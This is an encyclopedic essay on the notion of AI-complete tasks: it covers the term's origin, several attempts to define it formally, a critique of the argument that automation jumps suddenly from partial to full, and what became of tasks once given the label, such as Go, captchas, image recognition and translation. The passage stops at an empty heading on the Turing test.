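# AI-complete tasks and the idea of a sudden jump from partial to full automation of cognitive work

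## What "AI-complete" means and where the term came from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a task AI-complete when they believe that solving it is equivalent to building a generally intelligent machine. Erik Mueller put the idea in its simplest form in his 1987 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he wrote that anyone who could solve one problem in AI could solve all the others. His subject was daydreaming in computers, which he considered one of these problems. If solving one hard task does make it possible to solve the rest, machines might spend decades taking over the easier parts of intellectual work and then take over the hard parts within a short time.

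The name imitates "NP-complete", a term from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding a solution may take far too long. A completed Sudoku grid, for instance, is easy to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. A reduction turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. A fast solver for any NP-complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, so asking whether one NP-complete problem has a fast solution is the same as asking whether all of them do, as Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

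The analogy with NP-completeness is loose. Complexity theorists prove that a problem is NP-complete by producing reductions. When the term "AI-complete" came into use, nobody had defined the class of AI problems or written down a reduction between two of them (formal attempts began in the 2000s). People judged a problem AI-complete mainly because everyone who tried to solve it had failed. Complexity theory gives a reason to distrust that kind of evidence, because a problem can resist every attempt even if solving it would not provide a way to solve the others. For example, the best method known in 2011 for splitting a large number into its prime factors was far too slow to count as efficient, yet Aaronson reports strong evidence that factoring is not NP-complete.

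### From a footnote to the Jargon File

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how machines might understand diagrams, coined the term in the 1980s. The source for this is a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988), a master's thesis in political science that reviewed AI programs for modeling foreign-policy decisions and concluded that none was ready for practical use. Foreign ministries work mostly with text, so Mallery wanted programs that could read. He did not expect a full solution soon because, as the footnote explains, understanding natural language is AI-complete, meaning as difficult as making computers as intelligent as people. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012), which tries to define the notion formally, cites Mallery for listing foreign policy among the tasks conjectured to be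 AI-complete, although the footnote that defines the term is about language.

Three years later the word reached a wider public through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang that Raphael Finkel began at Stanford in 1975, according to its *Revision History*. Eric Raymond held the copyright in the version of March 1991. The entry in Raymond (1991), *The Jargon File*, applies "AI-complete" to problems whose solution presupposes a human-level artificial intelligence, and adds that such a problem is "in other words, just too hard". Its two examples are building a system that can see as well as a human and building one that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. Every attempt up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" that the problem seemed to require, even though both problems look like modular components that an engineer could finish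 separately and plug in.

That last sentence describes a track record up to a given date. Later editors changed the date but left almost everything else the same. The date is 1993 in one copy of *AI-complete* and 1996 in another, Cool Jargon of the Day's *AI-complete*.

The label meanwhile spread well beyond sight and speech. Yampolskiy's list of candidates from the literature includes machine translation, commonsense planning, dreaming, working out which sense of an ambiguous word a writer intends, and managing changes to biomedical databases of concepts. The people who nominated these tasks probably did not all have the same property in mind. The reference page on the forum LessWrong defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. According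 to the same page, though, people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem feels. The page also treats "AI-hard" as a synonym, but in stricter usage an AI-hard task is at least as hard as an AI-complete one and may be beyond humans too.

### Shapiro's reasons

The best source for an argument behind the term is the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, which he first published in the early 1990s and later revised. Shapiro applied the term to whole areas of research. He defined an area as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent computer program, and said that researchers in such an area may see themselves as attacking the entire AI problem from one side. He then gave a reason for each area.

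Shapiro's standard for natural language is the competence of a native speaker. People have expressed, or could express, virtually all human knowledge in language, and research had shown that a program needs encyclopedic knowledge to understand what it reads. He concludes that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. That conclusion is hasty, because a system could have a great deal of knowledge without being able to use it for every purpose. It is also unclear what "complete" means here, since Shapiro says elsewhere in the article that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so nobody can have them for a program.

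Robotics is AI-complete because an intelligent robot must adapt to new circumstances, which requires it to solve problems and learn. The argument for learning runs in the opposite direction, from learning to general intelligence. Shapiro asks why one would build an intelligent system when one could build a learning system and send it to school. The ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence, so learning is AI-complete.

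Knowledge representation and reasoning is the study of how a program stores what it knows and derives further knowledge from it. Shapiro holds that representation and reasoning together are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, though he does not argue the point at length. He is more careful about vision, saying that if "interpreting" an image is understood broadly enough, it may require general intelligence, and doing it correctly implies general intelligence.

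The case for calling problem solving and search AI-complete is the weakest. It relies on the fact that every area of AI consists of problems to solve, but this only reflects how broad the term "problem solving" is. A chess program belongs to this area because it searches for good moves, yet nobody would consider it a general intelligence.

These reasons mix two claims. For robotics, general intelligence, or at least its main ingredients, is a precondition, because no one can build the adaptable robot without first building something that solves problems and learns. For learning, general intelligence is a result, because the learning machine comes first and becomes intelligent afterwards. Both claims rule out a world in which the task is fully solved and general intelligence stays permanently out of reach, which is presumably why one label covers them, but they differ on timing. If a task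 needs general intelligence, the first machine to do it can already do everything else. If solving the task merely leads to general intelligence, there is a delay between the two, and Shapiro doesn't estimate how long the learning would take.

His condition on vision also matters. A program can read number plates, which is image interpretation in a narrow sense, without general intelligence. Explaining why one guest in a photograph of a dinner party is embarrassed is a different kind of task. The label "AI-complete" applies to the full human-level version of a task, and an engineer may be able to automate much of the task without reaching that level.

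Shapiro also describes a style of research that takes this route on purpose. Its practitioners use any technique that helps with the task at hand, including techniques that a generally intelligent being would probably never use. James Slagle's program SAINT, which solved integrals at the level of first-year calculus students, counted as AI when Slagle wrote it. Once commercial software could do much more, many people stopped thinking of such programs as AI at all. The example should make one wary of inferring from "people need intelligence for this" to "a machine would need general intelligence for this". (What became of Shapiro's own list is a separate story.)

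### Why the label was plausible: brittle expert systems

The AI programs that businesses and governments were buying in the 1980s made the inference seem more plausible than it does in the abstract. These were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as a large set of rules, typically pairing a pattern with an action, and drew practical conclusions from them. According to Mallery, the successful ones had between 300 and 15,000 rules. A moderately complex system took about two years to build, and much of the work was getting the rules from human experts, who often could not state what they knew.

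Such systems worked in small parts of a field where the boundaries were clear and little changed, but failed suddenly outside them. They could not tell when a case lay beyond their rules, had no common sense to fall back on and could not learn from the failure. Researchers called this the "brittleness" problem. In one of Mallery's examples, stock-trading programs that reacted to how fast prices were moving would all follow an accelerating trend and so accelerate it further, because none of them could recognise, as a human trader might, that prices had left any sensible range. In medicine, one of the first fields to try the technology, doctors verified a program's diagnosis before acting on it.

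Surprisingly, fairly simple programs could reproduce some specialist knowledge, while the ordinary understanding shared by every adult remained, in Mallery's phrase, "practically inscrutable". Success in one domain also didn't help much with the next, since programmers had to write new rules and shortcuts for each. An observer in 1988 could naturally have supposed that a single general ingredient was missing, that more rules would not supply it, and that a program which had it would be good at everything.

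This evidence, though, came only from programs built on hand-written rules. Mallery attributed their brittleness to storing finished rules without the particular cases behind them, which left the programs nothing to go back to when a rule failed. He saw programs that learn from examples and by analogy as the remedy. Brittleness showed that hand-written rules did not produce general competence, but it left open whether another technique would solve the same tasks one at a time or all together.

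### Tasks, jobs and the expectation of a jump

Cognitive work is work whose inputs and outputs are information, so a person could in principle do it at a computer. Drafting a contract is cognitive work and laying bricks is not, although a bricklayer does some cognitive work when estimating a price. A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. A foreign-policy analyst's job, for example, includes finding documents, reading them, judging what another government intends, writing a memorandum and persuading a superior to act on it.

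Automation is partial when machines do some of the tasks in a job or sector and humans are still needed for the rest. In the "electronic office" that Mallery recommended to foreign ministries, for example, the computer would index, file, retrieve and transmit, while the human would do the thinking. Sometimes the human share is very small. Yampolskiy describes a check-cashing system, Cyphermint, that relied on human workers for one step, comparing a snapshot of the customer with the photograph from enrolment. Automation is full when machines can do all the tasks without human help. Authors apply different tests for what machines "can" do, differing for instance on whether the machines must also be cheaper than people.

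The expectation of an abrupt change starts from the assumption that most cognitive jobs contain at least one AI-complete task. If so, people remain in all of those jobs until a machine can do that task, however many of the other tasks machines have taken over. A machine that can do it is generally intelligent and can also do whatever else is left, so automation passes from partial to full almost at once.

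Mallery, who recorded the term's origin, did not expect language work to be automated this way. His own language program, RELATUS, could process only English that was "literal and explicit", so human coders had to rewrite texts for it. He thought that a full solution would have to wait for human-level AI, but he foresaw a series of better language programs between 1988 and then, each leaving the coders less to rewrite. On this view, the human contribution shrinks year by year even though the task is AI-complete, and only the last remainder requires general intelligence. How much changes when that remainder is automated depends on how large it still is, and the three-sentence argument relies on the unstated assumption that it is large.

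The argument also conflates a jump in what AI can do with a jump in economic output. In a jump in ability, AI goes from failing at most of the remaining tasks to doing them all, either with a single new system or within a few months. A jump in output is a sudden rise in the quantity of goods and services, and it could happen without a jump in ability. If one human task limits an otherwise automated process, a modest improvement that removes this bottleneck could raise output a lot. Ability could also jump without a jump in output, because an AI that could suddenly do every cognitive task in a drug company would still have to wait for clinical trials.

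A jump in employment would be a sudden fall in the number of people whom employers pay for cognitive work. Employers may be slow to cut these jobs for reasons of law, habit or trust. They may keep people for years after a machine could do the job, then dismiss many of them in a single recession. Employment would then drop abruptly, long after the change in machines' ability.

Finally, a change can be fast without containing a jump. Forecasters who study technological progress call an advance a discontinuity when it puts some measure far above its earlier trend. They measure its size in years of past progress, so a single new system that achieves ten years of progress at the old rate is a ten-year discontinuity. If the share of cognitive tasks that machines can do rose from 10% to 100% over three years, by the same amount every month, many careers would end early, but the curve would contain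 no jump.

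## Attempts to define AI-completeness precisely

The argument for an abrupt change requires that a machine that can do one of the hard tasks can also do the others, or makes it easy to build machines that can. In complexity theory, reductions link problems in this way. *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks* (2022) tries to extend the idea to robots, starting from the textbook Turing reduction. In a Turing reduction, a program that solves problem A can consult an oracle for problem B, a black box that returns the solution to any instance of B. Theorists usually also require the program to run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Without such a limit, the program might solve A by brute force without consulting the oracle, and the reduction would not show how A relates to B.

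Since 2003, researchers have proposed several definitions of AI-completeness, or of something close to it. The two tests of each definition are whether it is exact enough to apply to a given task and whether it implies anything about the other tasks that machines cannot yet do.

### Hardness by agreement

The earliest of these definitions comes from computer security. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) wanted tests that would keep automated programs off websites, such as the programs students wrote to vote in a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. A captcha is a test that most humans can pass and current programs can't, such as reading a distorted word. To argue that a test was hard for programs, the researchers needed to define a hard AI problem.

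"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a triple, P = (S, D, f). S is a set of instances, such as pictures of distorted words. D is a probability distribution over S, which determines how often each instance comes up. The function f gives the right answer to each instance as a string of bits. Some nonzero fraction of people must be able to answer instances drawn from D correctly with a probability above a threshold δ. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it takes at most time τ on any instance and answers correctly with a probability of at least δ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

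The last clause makes hardness a matter of opinion, as von Ahn and colleagues admit. Cryptographers similarly assume that nobody can factor very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that, on a mechanistic view of the mind, it is impossible to prove that no program could pass, because the human brain is itself a program that passes. They also warn readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye", since it need not cover everything that people call AI. The definition lets humans take any amount of time, even hundreds of years.

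The paper does contain real reductions. A test qualifies as a captcha only if there is a program that turns any successful attack on the test into a solution to some hard AI problem. For instance, a program that could reliably pass the distorted-word test would have solved a long-open problem in machine vision. But each reduction connects one test to one problem, and a solution to that problem need not help with any other. The paper therefore defines what makes an AI problem hard, but not what would make one complete. Every problem that met the definition in 2003 could have been solved separately, decades apart, without contradicting anything in the paper.

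The definition also fits some cognitive work badly. It is easy to specify f for a distorted word, which has one right answer, but no function f lists the many acceptable versions of a memorandum or a conversation.

### Measuring the human's share

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, describe a human-assisted Turing machine, an ordinary computer that can pass questions to a human, who acts as an oracle. In the simplest version, the human answers certain yes-or-no questions correctly and in constant time. Yampolskiy describes three refinements, in which the human may take longer over longer questions, may be right only with some probability, or may perform better for a reward.

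The complexity of a problem on such a machine is a pair, ⟨human effort, machine effort⟩, with each part a function of the input size, n. *AI-Completeness* (Šekrst, 2020) reports that optical character recognition, which turns printed or handwritten text into machine-readable text, likely has complexity ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩. The human effort stays fixed however long the text is, while the machine effort grows polynomially with n. Presumably a person identifies a limited number of characters and the machine learns to recognise the rest.

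The other task is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether the partner is a human or a program. If the human oracle remembers the earlier sentences, the complexity of a conversation of n sentences is ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩, because the human's work and the machine's work both grow in proportion to its length. If the machine has to resend the whole history with each new sentence, its work rises to O(n²). Over 100 sentences, for example, it sends 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 sentences. If reading time also counts, the human's work rises to O(n²) too.

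Pairing human effort with machine effort therefore measures partial automation by degrees. Shahaf and Amir hoped to measure progress in AI on one scale instead of a separate one for each problem. When the human's share of a task falls from O(n) to O(1), one person can handle any volume of it. However, the scale is coarse because the notation ignores constant factors. If a translator who used to write every sentence now corrects one in twenty, nearly all of the writing has been automated, but the human effort is still O(n). Much of the automation that employers notice would not show up on this scale.

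AI models can also take the human's role in the machine. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (2024) describes a conventional program that sends queries to a set of AI models, checks the answers and asks again if they fail the check. Someone could convert a human-assisted machine into this kind by handing over one type of query at a time, and nothing in either machine model implies that the last few types would be handed over together.

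### Yampolskiy's human oracle

Yampolskiy's 2012 paper copies the structure of NP-completeness most closely. It starts with a human oracle, a function that takes in a string of text or data and returns the answer that humans would give. There are two versions. HumanBest can compute anything that any human mind can compute, so it is the union of all human abilities. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds. An AI problem is any problem that a human oracle can solve. Three definitions follow:

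- A problem C is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into C.
- A problem H is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to H by a polynomial-time Turing reduction. H itself may be beyond humans.
- A problem X is AI-easy if a polynomial-time program with an oracle for some AI problem can solve X. Sorting a list is AI-easy, since the program can sort it without consulting the oracle.

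Yampolskiy then offers a two-step proof that the Turing test is AI-complete. The first step is to show that the test is an AI problem. Passing it takes human-like performance, which human oracles produce by definition, so a human oracle can pass. The second step is to show that every other AI problem can be converted into the test. Any problem that the human oracle can solve has an input string that encodes the problem and an output string that encodes the solution. The judge can give the hidden partner the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. This conversion only involves copying text, so it takes polynomial time.

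The second step fails for HumanBest, the version that Yampolskiy's main definition describes. Given a conjecture that only three living specialists could prove, HumanBest returns the proof. But a program can pass the Turing test by answering as an ordinary person would, and most people would say they couldn't prove the conjecture. A judge would learn nothing from that reply about whether the hidden partner is human, and someone who needed the proof couldn't get it from such a program.

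There are two ways to repair the argument. The first is to use HumanAverage throughout, so that AI problems include only what the average person can do. The conversion then looks sound, but the average person can't draft a merger agreement, so drafting one is no longer an AI problem, and a machine that solves an AI-complete problem might still be unable to do it. This seriously limits what the definition can show about automating all cognitive work, much of which is specialist work. The second is to change the test so that the judge compares each answer with that of the best human on that particular question. The conversion works again, but the test now requires a machine to do whatever any human can do, which makes it AI-complete by definition.

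A problem that is complete almost by definition can still be useful. NP has one too, which is to decide whether some input makes a given program answer "yes" within a given time limit. NP-completeness became important because theorists reduced problems like this to others that looked very different. Yampolskiy cites as a precedent Richard Karp's 1972 paper, which showed that 21 problems were NP-complete. The value of AI-completeness theory therefore depends largely on its further reductions.

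Both oracles are also less well defined than they look. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that humans differ greatly in education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed way to aggregate their abilities and no standard distribution of tasks on which to compare them. It is unclear, for example, what the average of a million people's essays would be. Where a simple average won't work, Yampolskiy suggests an aggregate answer, as in the wisdom of crowds. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) criticises an attempt to show that learning to behave like a human is computationally intractable. It objects that nobody can prove a reduction from a mathematical problem to one about human behaviour without rigorously defining how that behaviour is distributed. At best, one could check the reduction by experiment. The objection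 applies equally to a proof that the Turing test is AI-complete.

Yampolskiy also limits how a computer may help the human inside the oracle. Software may play a video file, because a person can't watch raw bits, but it may not do any of the thinking. Much cognitive work fails this condition. Engineers check bridge designs with simulation software, and accountants use spreadsheets, to solve problems that an unaided person might not be able to solve in a lifetime.

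### The reductions to questions, speech and programs

Yampolskiy's next candidate is question answering, which is an AI problem because humans can do it. To show that it is complete, he supposes an oracle for question answering and uses it to pass a Turing test. He turns each of the judge's statements into a question, puts it to the oracle and sends back the answer. He adds that the questions must be able to carry information from earlier in the conversation. Without this requirement, he thought, the task could already be done by machines of the time such as IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

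An oracle that only gave correct answers would fail the Turing test, because it would multiply two twelve-digit numbers as easily as it named the capital of France. The program has to ask the oracle what a person would reply at that point in the conversation. An oracle that can answer every such question already passes the test, so the reduction is nearly trivial.

The reduction from question answering to speech understanding is more like those used in complexity theory. Text-to-speech software reads a written question aloud, and the speech oracle answers it. The software is fast and contains no knowledge of the question's subject, so all the intelligence must come from the oracle. But the reduction works only if "speech understanding" includes answering what one hears. A system that only transcribed speech, even perfectly, would return the judge's question as text without answering it.

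Yampolskiy's first AI-hard problem is programming, which he defines as taking a description in ordinary language and producing source code that meets all of its requirements, stated and unstated. An oracle for programming can pass the Turing test if, for each statement S from the judge, someone asks it to write a program that responds to S as an average human would, then runs the program. ("Average human" is Yampolskiy's phrase, which supports the complaint that the test calls only for ordinary answers.) He classes programming as AI-hard but not AI-complete, because humans cannot solve every instance of it. His example is "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which nobody was known to be able to do in 2012.

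This argument relies on a broad definition of "programming". To write a program that replies suitably to "My father died on Tuesday", the programmer has to know a suitable reply, which the program can then print with one line of code. Any request that can be put into words, including a request for legal advice, becomes a programming problem in the same way. A machine could do everything a commercial software team does and still fall well short of "programming" in Yampolskiy's sense, so his result provides no reason to expect that automating software jobs would also automate everything else.

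### Chess and the trouble with finite tasks

Yampolskiy also gives the rule of thumb that a problem is not AI-complete if its instances cannot hold all the information in a Turing test question. He says chess is not AI-complete because a starting position on a standard board can encode only limited information. He gives no figures, but there are roughly 10⁴⁴ to 10⁴⁵ legal chess positions, so specifying one takes between 146 and 150 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of positions). At eight bits per character, that is fewer than 19 characters of text. The 17-character question "Why is she upset?" would fit, but the story it refers to would not. Compression might make room for a sentence or two.

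The numbers imply that one board cannot hold a general question. They don't quite prove that chess isn't AI-complete, because a Turing reduction can consult its oracle many times and could in principle spread a long question over many boards. A stronger argument is that chess on a standard board is finite. A table with 10⁴⁵ rows could list the best move in every position, and a program containing that table would not need a chess oracle. Complexity theorists study how the work grows as the input grows without limit. For a finite problem the work eventually stops growing, so a polynomial-time program could have everything the oracle provides built in.

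Aaronson uses a finite lookup table to show that computability theory contains no obstacle to passing the Turing test. He observes that people judge one another to be conscious after a short exchange, for which he generously allows up to 10²⁰ bits. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, together with the reply that a given person would make next. The table would be finite, though far too big to fit in the observable universe.

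The lookup table is a bigger problem for Yampolskiy's definition. If humans can only take in inputs up to a maximum length, then every AI problem is finite, and for each one there is a polynomial-time program with all the answers built in. That program counts as a reduction from its problem to any other AI problem, even though it ignores the oracle. The definition, read literally and with the Turing reductions Yampolskiy uses, would therefore make tic-tac-toe AI-complete.

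One possible way to rule out a giant lookup table is to let conversations grow without limit, but Aaronson doubts that this makes sense for a test defined in terms of human beings, whose capacity for conversation is finite. To the extent that it does make sense, he thinks the growth rate is still worth asking about. Another way is to limit the size of the program that performs the reduction. This seems closer to what people mean when they call a task AI-complete, namely that once the task is solved, a modest amount of ordinary engineering should be enough for the rest. But the definition would then depend on what counts as modest and no longer on polynomial time.

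### Solutions that are merely good

Even a sound proof of AI-completeness would have little bearing on systems that do a task well but imperfectly, as machines and people do most tasks. Šekrst holds that AI-completeness still has no complete mathematical formalisation, and argues that nobody should demand exact solutions. People do well on the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) without always finding the best route. She expects machine learning to approach NP-complete and AI-complete problems this way too.

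This is reasonable as a view of engineering, but it weakens the link between tasks. A reduction guarantees that an exact solver for one problem yields an exact solver for another, but an approximate solver for one does not generally yield an equally good approximate solver for the other. The knapsack and travelling-salesman problems, for example, are both NP-complete in their yes-or-no versions but differ greatly in how well they can be approximated. In the knapsack problem, one chooses the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit, and fast algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best value. For the travelling-salesman problem with arbitrary distances, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a route within a thousand times the shortest length, unless P = NP.

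An average success rate on one task does not reliably carry over to another either. A translation system might be right 99% of the time on the sentences that people usually write. Legal problems disguised as sentences to translate would be highly unusual, so the 99% figure would no longer apply. This is why von Ahn and colleagues were right to include the distribution D in their definition.

### Methods that carry over

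In April 2007, Timothy Chow proposed a looser definition in *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics (Chow, 2007). Under this definition, a problem is AI-complete if the methods used to produce something that solves it can also be used to produce something that solves any other problem requiring intelligence. The first machine need not be useful for the second problem, as long as its builders could use the same methods to build one that is.

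Chow's candidates for AI-complete tasks were writing great novels and, more controversially, producing first-rate original mathematics. He considered tic-tac-toe "*demonstrably*" not AI-complete, because people know how to build a perfect player but learn nothing from it about how to build a mathematician. He thought the same of Othello, where computers had needed only a few human concepts to surpass every human player, and saw chess becoming another such case. Go was the best remaining candidate among games, since the programs of 2007 were "hopelessly bad" at it, but Chow conjectured that no two-player strategy game that humans can comfortably follow is AI-complete.

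Joe Shipman (2007), replying under the same title, agreed that great novels are harder than games but objected that nobody can define a great novel. He proposed bestselling novels instead, because "bestselling" has a clear meaning. He suspected that writing them is AI-complete because humans find it very hard, which is evidence that the task is difficult but not that the methods for solving it would transfer to other tasks. His other candidates included Turing's imitation game, translation from English into Chinese graded by a panel of fluent judges, and recognizing letters in any possible typeface.

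In *AI-completeness* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, considered the notion worthwhile even though no one had proved any problem to be AI-complete. He suggested a formal candidate, the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, that is, true under every interpretation of its terms. A machine that could do this and find examples for claims of existence could solve any problem that can be stated in first-order logic. McCarthy acknowledged that no algorithm can decide validity in every case. Shipman replied that the problem therefore looks AI-hard, and that it would be AI-complete only if Church's thesis failed for human beings, meaning that people could compute things that no computer can.

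A few days into the exchange, Chow noticed that the candidate tasks differed in timescale. Great novels and first-rate mathematics take years, while a game of Go or a translation takes hours, although the player or translator has trained for years. If the only AI-complete tasks are those at which people excel by working for years in large communities, Go is ruled out automatically. Chow was reluctant to settle for this because two of Shipman's short tasks, translating poetry and reading captchas, also seemed halfway plausible. Timescale matters for automation because most jobs consist of work that people finish within hours or weeks. If AI-complete tasks all take years, machines could do nearly everything in an ordinary office before they could do any AI-complete task.

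The weak point of Chow's definition is the word "methods", because a task may be solved by several methods, only some of which carry over. If it is enough that *some* successful method carries over, tic-tac-toe qualifies, since one could build a general intelligence and explain the rules to it. So the definition has to mean that *every* successful method carries over. But nobody can survey every method that might ever work, so nobody can establish in advance that a task is AI-complete. A single special-purpose solution is enough to show that a task isn't AI-complete, which is how Chow rules out tic-tac-toe.

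Chow's version is still closer than Yampolskiy's to the argument for a sudden jump, because engineers do reuse methods. It lacks only a limit on how long the transfer between tasks can take. Methods that carried over from translation to law after ten years of data collection and a new round of research would satisfy the definition, but the change would not be sudden, since lawyers would have had ten years' notice.

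### "Not before AGI" and "reusable for AGI"

*Superintelligence Reading Group* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong in September 2014. The first instalment included the suggestion that common sense and language understanding are AI-complete. One participant, John_Maxwell, thought the weakest argument in the chapter was its assumption that AI-completeness is real.

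Another participant found the notion "quite seductive" because borrowing reductions from complexity theory makes it sound technical. The participant noted that nobody had described how to turn a program with perfect command of language into one that proves theorems, although one might try teaching it as one teaches a child. They then separated two classes of problem that people might want to call AI-complete: those that human programmers probably won't solve before someone builds an AI at or above human level, and those whose solutions people could fairly easily repurpose to build such an AI. They thought perfect machine translation probably wouldn't come before AGI, but were much less convinced that a perfect translator would help anyone build AGI.

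The classes are easy to confuse because in both cases the problem is solved at roughly the same time as AGI arrives, but they support different predictions. If translation is reusable for AGI, a perfect translator is cause for alarm or celebration even if it can only translate, because its makers are close to a machine that can do the rest. If translation merely won't be solved before AGI, something else will already have made general intelligence possible by the time a perfect translator arrives, and the translator will have contributed nothing to it.

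The label "not before AGI" can also be true for a trivial reason. If AGI means a machine that can do *all* cognitive tasks, then AGI arrives when the last task is automated. The label would be correct for that task even if machines had mastered the others one at a time over fifty years, with no sudden jump.

More recently, Groppe and Jain (2024), in *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems*, similarly defined a problem as AI-complete if it is beyond artificial narrow intelligence, which handles specific tasks, and requires AGI for human-level performance. Their example was again machine translation. They concluded that no task-specific algorithm can do it because it involves processing two languages, reasoning, knowledge, an understanding of context and social intelligence, all at once. They held that the AI systems of the time could solve only restricted versions of such problems.

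A task that needs several abilities at once does not necessarily need general intelligence, because a system built only for that task could combine them. The definition also assumes that every system is either narrow or general, but Groppe and Jain's own history of the field includes exceptions. They describe OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as far from AGI but too advanced to count as narrow, and its successor GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI. If such an intermediate system mastered translation, the definition would not be enough to determine whether translation had been AI-complete.

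### What the vagueness amounts to

People who object that AI-completeness is vague may mean only that it has borderline cases, which is a minor fault. A forecast of a wet summer can be useful even though nobody can say exactly how many rainy days make a summer wet. The more serious problem is that defining AI-completeness more precisely has not made it more useful for prediction.

Apart from its appeal to what researchers agree on, von Ahn and colleagues' definition is precise once someone has fixed the instances, thresholds and time limit, but it implies nothing about other tasks. Shahaf and Amir's pair is also precise, given a model of the human. Tracking the pair over time could reveal a trend in the human share of a task, but the pair provides no reason to expect that trend to end in a jump. Yampolskiy's definition requires every AI problem to convert into the complete one, which seems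 to make the jump argument precise. However, its main proof assumes that an ordinary person's answers are as good as the best human's, and its polynomial-time condition excludes nothing when human abilities are finite.

Chow's definition and the "reusable for AGI" version would support a forecast if anyone could show that a task met them. Both leave open how much adaptation is allowed and how long it may take, and a forecast of sudden change depends on those two quantities.

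A precise definition could specify a list of tasks, a standard of performance for each, and a budget for adaptation. A task would be complete relative to the list if developers who meet the standard on that task can meet it on all the others within, say, six months and at a tenth of the original cost. A claim that a task is complete could then be tested. If a system met the standard on translation but still failed at contract law a year later, despite a serious effort to adapt it, that would be evidence that translation is not complete. Such a claim would also support a forecast. But it is a hypothesis about engineering, which only experience with real systems can confirm, and none of the definitions proposed so far takes this form.

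## What happened to the tasks once called AI-complete

Even without an agreed list of tasks, the label implies a rough prediction that once a machine does one of them as well as people do, machines should be able to do the rest of cognitive work immediately or soon afterwards. Researchers have called enough tasks AI-complete since the 1980s to compare this prediction with events. The comparison depends on the measure of "human level" used for each task and on which work still needed people when a machine reached that level.

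### Go, distorted words and photographs

In 2007 Chow suggested Go to anyone who still wanted to argue that a board game was AI-complete, although he didn't believe Go was. In the same exchange, Mitch Harris thought it would be "cheating" to offer a very large neural network as a solution to an AI-complete problem. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers. Chow saw no reason to rule neural networks out, but pointed out that they could not play decent Go or translate Shakespeare into good Chinese.

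Nine years later, in March 2016, a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. It could only play Go, and people still wrote the world's software, contracts and proofs. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, so the method carried over to other board games, but it did not produce a program that could translate.

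By 2014, programs could solve the distorted-word captchas of von Ahn and colleagues. Google reported that year that a network it had developed to read house numbers in street photographs could also solve the hardest puzzles in its own captcha system 99.8% of the time. In 2012, Yampolskiy had listed services that used people because programs weren't good enough. Some firms paid workers in developing countries to solve captchas, volunteers corrected the errors that character-recognition software made in scanned books, and online games had players label pictures. Neural networks soon took over much of this work, but the programs that solved captchas did not take over any of lawyers' tasks.

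Captchas are a small part of vision, which was one of the two original examples in the Jargon File. The usual measure of progress in the 2010s was ImageNet, a contest in which a program gets five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. A person who had practised was wrong 5.1% of the time, and in February 2015 a network from Microsoft reached 4.9%. The "human level" figure came from that one person, and a second person with less practice made more than twice as many errors. The contest also tested only object recognition, and a network that could tell apart dozens of dog breeds still could not explain why a guest at a dinner party looked embarrassed.

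### Translation

Yampolskiy listed machine translation among his candidate AI-complete tasks in 2012, and Groppe and Jain still used it as their example in 2024. Microsoft researchers announced in 2018 that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese-to-English news, but their raters had judged sentences one at a time, which can miss errors such as a company's name changing partway through an article. When researchers in Zurich and Edinburgh showed professional translators whole articles, the translators preferred the human versions.

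The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an evaluation close to the panel of fluent judges that Shipman wanted in 2007. In its 2024 round, professional annotators marked errors in translations for eleven language pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic sold for general use, finished in the top group for most pairs, ahead of many translation-only systems. It is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. The organisers still put "MT Is Not Solved Yet" in the title of their report, and in 2025 they called for an end to evaluation on easy test sets. About 2024 is therefore a fair date for machine translation reaching human level on everyday documents in widely used languages. Poetry and languages with little written material were harder, and most office work still needed people.

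### The Turing test

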